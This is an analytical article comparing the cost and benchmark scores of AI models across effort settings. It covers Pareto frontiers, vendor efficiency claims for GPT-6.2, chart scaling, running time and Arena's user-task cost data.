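| GPT-6.1 Sol, low | $0.16 | 35 | 37.1 | No | — |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, medium | $0.17 | 38 | 38 | Yes | $1.11 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, high | $0.26 | 42 | 42 | Yes | $2.25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, medium | $0.36 | 46 | 46 | Yes | $2.50 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high | $0.59 | 50 | 50 | Yes | $5.75 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, xhigh | $0.76 | 52 | 52 | Yes | $8.50 |
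| GPT-6.1 Sol, max | $1.27 | 55 | 55 | Yes | $17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, xhigh | $6.05 | 57 | 57.9 | No | — |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | $7.76 | 59 | 59 | Yes | $162 |

Three settings are on the Pareto frontier but not on the hull, and they miss it for different reasons.

GPT-6.1 Sol at low effort is on the frontier only because it costs a cent less than Terra at medium effort. Terra scores 3 points higher at that setting, so hardly anyone should choose Sol at low effort.

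Claude Opus 5.5 at xhigh is a much closer case. Sending 74% of tasks to Gemini 4 Carbon and 26% to GPT-6.1 Sol at maximum effort would cost the same $6.05 and score 57.9. If each score has a standard error of 1.5 points (a rough figure for this index) and the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, Opus would score higher than this mix about one time in four. A buyer who would rather use one model than two can reasonably keep Opus on the list.

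For Claude Haiku 5.5, the rounding of the costs decides. If GPT-6 Luna's cent is really 1.4 cents, Haiku is a corner after all.

(The leaderboard also has two models at $0.00, K2 Horizon 375B with a score of 18 and Command A+ with 6. That is presumably a free offer or a missing price, so the table leaves them out. Taken at face value, K2 Horizon would knock Luna off the frontier, and Haiku would still miss the hull.)

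OpenAI has eight of the nine corners, but the last column is probably the most useful part of the table. Going from GPT-6.1 Sol's xhigh setting to its maximum costs $17 per extra point, and the next step to Gemini costs almost ten times that. These dollar amounts are rough because an index point isn't exactly one solved task, but that imprecision is unlikely to explain a tenfold jump. A company would need to value those last four points very highly to justify the step to Gemini.

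### What the November releases changed

Readers can add a few of the later results to this table by hand. GPT-6 Astra cost $6.24 per task at maximum effort. GPT-6.2 Sol cost 15% as much, or about $0.94 per task, and scored 57.

That point removes three corners from the hull, all of them GPT-6.1 Sol settings. It dominates the maximum effort setting outright. The high and xhigh settings now fall below the hull, because a mix of GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol at medium effort would score 50.4 at the price of high, which scores 50, and 53.6 at the price of xhigh, which scores 52. Opus 5.5 at xhigh also drops off the Pareto frontier, because it has the same score as GPT-6.2 Sol at more than six times the cost.

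Meta is probably on the frontier at least partly because of Muse Ember, a small model released in early November. Artificial Analysis reported that it scored 36, the same as Claude Haiku 5.5 at maximum effort, and cost about $0.14, a third as much. Added to the October table, that result would be a corner of the frontier, roughly a point above the line between two of Terra's settings.

Google disappeared from the frontier, so some model must at least match Gemini 4 Carbon's score, by then 60, without costing more. The most likely candidate is GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored about 62. Google followed a day later with Gemini 4 Neon, which Artificial Analysis (2026) placed slightly above Carbon at about 17% lower cost per task. Based on Carbon's October cost, Neon would cost around $6.40 per task. Whether that puts Google back on the frontier depends on whether GPT-6.2 Astra costs more.

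Fable 5.2 is on the frontier because it has the highest score, whatever it costs. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* ranked its max, xhigh and high settings in the first three places. Its place on the frontier is therefore no evidence that it is good value. To judge that, a buyer needs the slope from the next corner down, which compares the added score with the added cost.

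### One model, several points

The table treats each effort setting as a separate product, and for a buyer that's what it is. GPT-6.1 Sol alone runs from 35 points at $0.16 to 55 points at $1.27. The fair comparison between two models is between their whole curves. In July, for example, Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) found that for every setting of GPT-5.6 Terra, a setting of Sol or Luna was at least as good a deal. Terra was the middle model of the range, and nobody had a reason to pay for it on these tests. (Its successor did much better, with three of October's corners.)

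Comparing settings with the same name doesn't solve the problem, because each developer decides what the names mean. The "high" setting cost $0.59 per task for GPT-6.1 Sol and $3.46 for Claude Opus 5.5.

When a chart shows only one point per model, the choice of effort setting can change which model looks cheaper. At maximum effort, Opus 5.5 scored 58 for $10.04 and GPT-6 Astra scored 57 for $6.24, so Astra looks 38% cheaper for a negligible loss in score. One setting lower, Opus also scored 57 and cost $6.05, slightly less than Astra. OpenAI could have published the first comparison and Anthropic the second, both using accurate numbers.

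The top setting is often the worst value. In the index's early September version, raising Fable 5.1 from xhigh to max, its top setting, added one point and $1.04 per task. On version 5, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 50 at xhigh and 49 at max, a difference well within the noise, while the cost rises by more than noise, from $10.85 to $12.99.

The lowest setting can also be poor value. GPT-6.1 Terra scored 30 for $0.23 with reasoning switched off, compared with 38 for $0.17 at medium effort. This may be because a model that doesn't plan needs more steps to finish, and so rereads more text.

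### Testing the claims for GPT-6.2

OpenAI said the GPT-6.2 models give better results "with fewer output tokens" and supported this with cost ratios on particular benchmarks. Newsroom America lists these ratios, and *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) repeats the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beats GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost.

A cost ratio depends on both price and token use, and public price lists let readers partly separate the two. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the price of fresh input and output fell to 80% of its old level, and the price of cached input fell to 40%. If token use stayed the same, the new model would cost between 40% and 80% as much as the old one, depending on how many of the tokens were cached input.

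| OpenAI's comparison | Claimed cost | Cost from prices alone | Token saving still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra against GPT-6 Astra, Terminal-Bench-Science | Under a third | 40% to 80% | At least 17% to 58% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol against GPT-6.2 Astra, FrontierCode 2.0 | About a fifth | 25% | About 20% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol against GPT-6 Astra, LifeVal | About a seventh | 10% to 20% | Possibly none |
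| GPT-6.2 Astra against Fable 5.2, Agents' Last Exam | 5% | About the same | About 95% |

The first claim implies that the new model uses fewer tokens. The LifeVal claim could be true even if Sol used as many tokens as GPT-6 Astra. The customer would still save money, but only through a lower price per token, which a rival could match overnight.

The 5% figure stands out from the others. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 have the same input and output prices, so Fable would have to use about 20 times as many tokens to produce that gap. On the Artificial Analysis index, the previous versions of these models differed by only about a factor of two at maximum effort. Agents' Last Exam may suit OpenAI's model that much better, but part of the gap could come from different effort settings or from the nine fallback tasks missing from Fable's result.

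Willison's standing test, a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, gives some idea of how much the setting matters. He ran the same prompt at three settings, and these are the costs in cents:

| Model | High | Xhigh | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 11.55 | 17.70 | 88.71 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 18.37 | 33.85 | 63.21 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.41 | 6.74 | 13.69 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's drawing cost almost eight times as much at max as at high. Despite its lower prices, the new Astra was 40% more expensive than the old one at max, though it was 37% cheaper at high and 48% cheaper at xhigh. These figures come from one prompt run once, so the exact numbers mean little, but the claim of "fewer output tokens" clearly doesn't necessarily hold at every setting.

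OpenAI's choice of comparison model also makes the new Sol look better. Three of its comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, an expensive model that GPT-6.1 Sol had already beaten at most settings by October. The new Sol scores 2 index points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol and costs about a quarter less ($0.94 instead of $1.27). Sol's prices didn't change, so the saving should come from using fewer tokens. This is a solid improvement, but much less dramatic than "15% of the cost".

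The choice of benchmark also affects how the models compare. On FrontierCode, OpenAI could report that GPT-6.2 Sol nearly matched GPT-6.2 Astra. On Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index, Astra scored no better than its predecessor and Sol scored 3 points worse, mostly because Sol left key facts out of its answers to questions about code. But several settings of both models were on that index's cost frontier, so its results support the claim of efficiency better than the claim of progress.

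### Scales, dates and percentages

The choice of cost axis can make a model look better without any change to the data. Willison describes the Artificial Analysis chart as having a logarithmic cost axis, a dotted Pareto line and a green box labelled "Most attractive quadrant". On such an axis, the step from $1.27 to $7.76 is as wide as the step from $0.17 to $1.04, so paying $6.49 more looks no worse than paying $0.87 more. A linear axis is better for judging an expensive model, but it would squeeze eight of October's nine corners into the leftmost sixth of the chart, making it nearly useless for choosing among cheap ones. A model inside the green box can still be dominated by another.

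Using an outdated price for a rival's model has a similar effect. If a competitor had calculated Fable 5.1's cost with Fable 5's rate for cached input, it would have gotten $5.16 per task instead of $3.76, which is 37% too high.

The same gain in score can be expressed as different percentages. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* compared a doubling of cost, from $4,970 to $9,940 for a full run of the index, with "5.7 percent more performance". The gain was 3.5 points, which would be 9% if expressed as a cut in the points the older model missed. Neither percentage is enough for a buyer to decide whether to pay. According to the article, Anthropic also bills for requests that Fable's safeguards pass on to the older model, a cost that token prices don't show.

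### When the axis is time

Running time may matter more than price to someone waiting for an answer. Epoch AI plotted accuracy against running time and found that halving the error rate along the frontier typically makes a model 2 to 6 times slower, depending on the benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, the September 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Flash got 53% of the questions wrong, while OpenAI's o3-mini at medium effort got 26% wrong and took 5.8 times as long. DeepSeek R1 is far off this frontier because it took 15 times as long as o3-mini and did slightly worse.

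Epoch's data end in May 2025 and come from comparing different models on fairly easy tests. Raising the effort setting on one current model yields a much smaller improvement. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra takes 3.1 minutes per task on the Artificial Analysis index at low effort and 19.2 minutes at maximum, about six times as long. The share of points it misses falls only from 57% to 43%.

Output speed is a poor guide to waiting time, just as token price is a poor guide to cost. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite generates 439 tokens per second and GPT-6.1 Terra generates 91, but Terra at low effort finishes a task sooner because it uses far fewer tokens. It also scores 29, compared with 12 for Flash-Lite.

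Time is less stable than cost because it depends on how busy the developer's servers are. Another measurement of GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort gave 22.2 minutes. The model was generating 39 tokens per second instead of 45, which accounts for the whole difference.

A buyer can combine time and model cost by putting a dollar value on the wait. If an employee who costs $60 an hour has to wait for the result, GPT-6 Astra's 19.2 minutes add $19.20 to the $6.24 for the model, for a total of $25.44. At xhigh the total is $9.40 + $3.66 = $13.06, roughly half as much, for a score 2 points lower. If the job runs overnight, the wait costs nothing and the buyer can use the dollar frontier alone.

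### When the tasks come from users

Every cost so far comes from tasks that a test maker chose. Arena, the voting site formerly called LMArena, has measured the cost of jobs its users give to agents, using data from more than 1.7 million sessions. It splits each session into tasks. For example, if a user asks for a piece of music arranged for violin and discusses the details for four turns, that counts as one task.

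Later tasks in a session cost more, because the model has to process everything that came before. Users also stay longer with models they like, so a plain average would make popular models look expensive. Arena therefore counts only the first three tasks of each session. That makes the comparison fairer, but a company whose agents work in one session all day should expect to pay more than the listed cost.

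Arena offers separate frontiers for cheap, median and expensive tasks (the 25th, 50th and 95th percentiles of cost). The median is a good guide to the cost of a typical task, but it can badly underestimate the total bill. If 95 tasks cost $0.10 each and five cost $10 each, the median is $0.10 and the average is about $0.60. When a buyer splits tasks between two models, the average cost falls on a straight line between theirs, but percentiles generally don't. On these charts, a buyer should therefore use the Pareto frontier rather than a convex hull.

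The ranking also depends on the kind of work. Arena compared models that newer versions have since replaced. Claude Opus 5 at high effort led overall and on office work, GPT-5.6 Sol at xhigh led on code, and Opus 5 at max led on chat. The cheap models' rankings changed most. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did well on code but fell more than twenty places on chat. A buyer who picked either of them from a coding frontier to answer customers' questions would have saved money but ended up with a model that users liked much less for that job.
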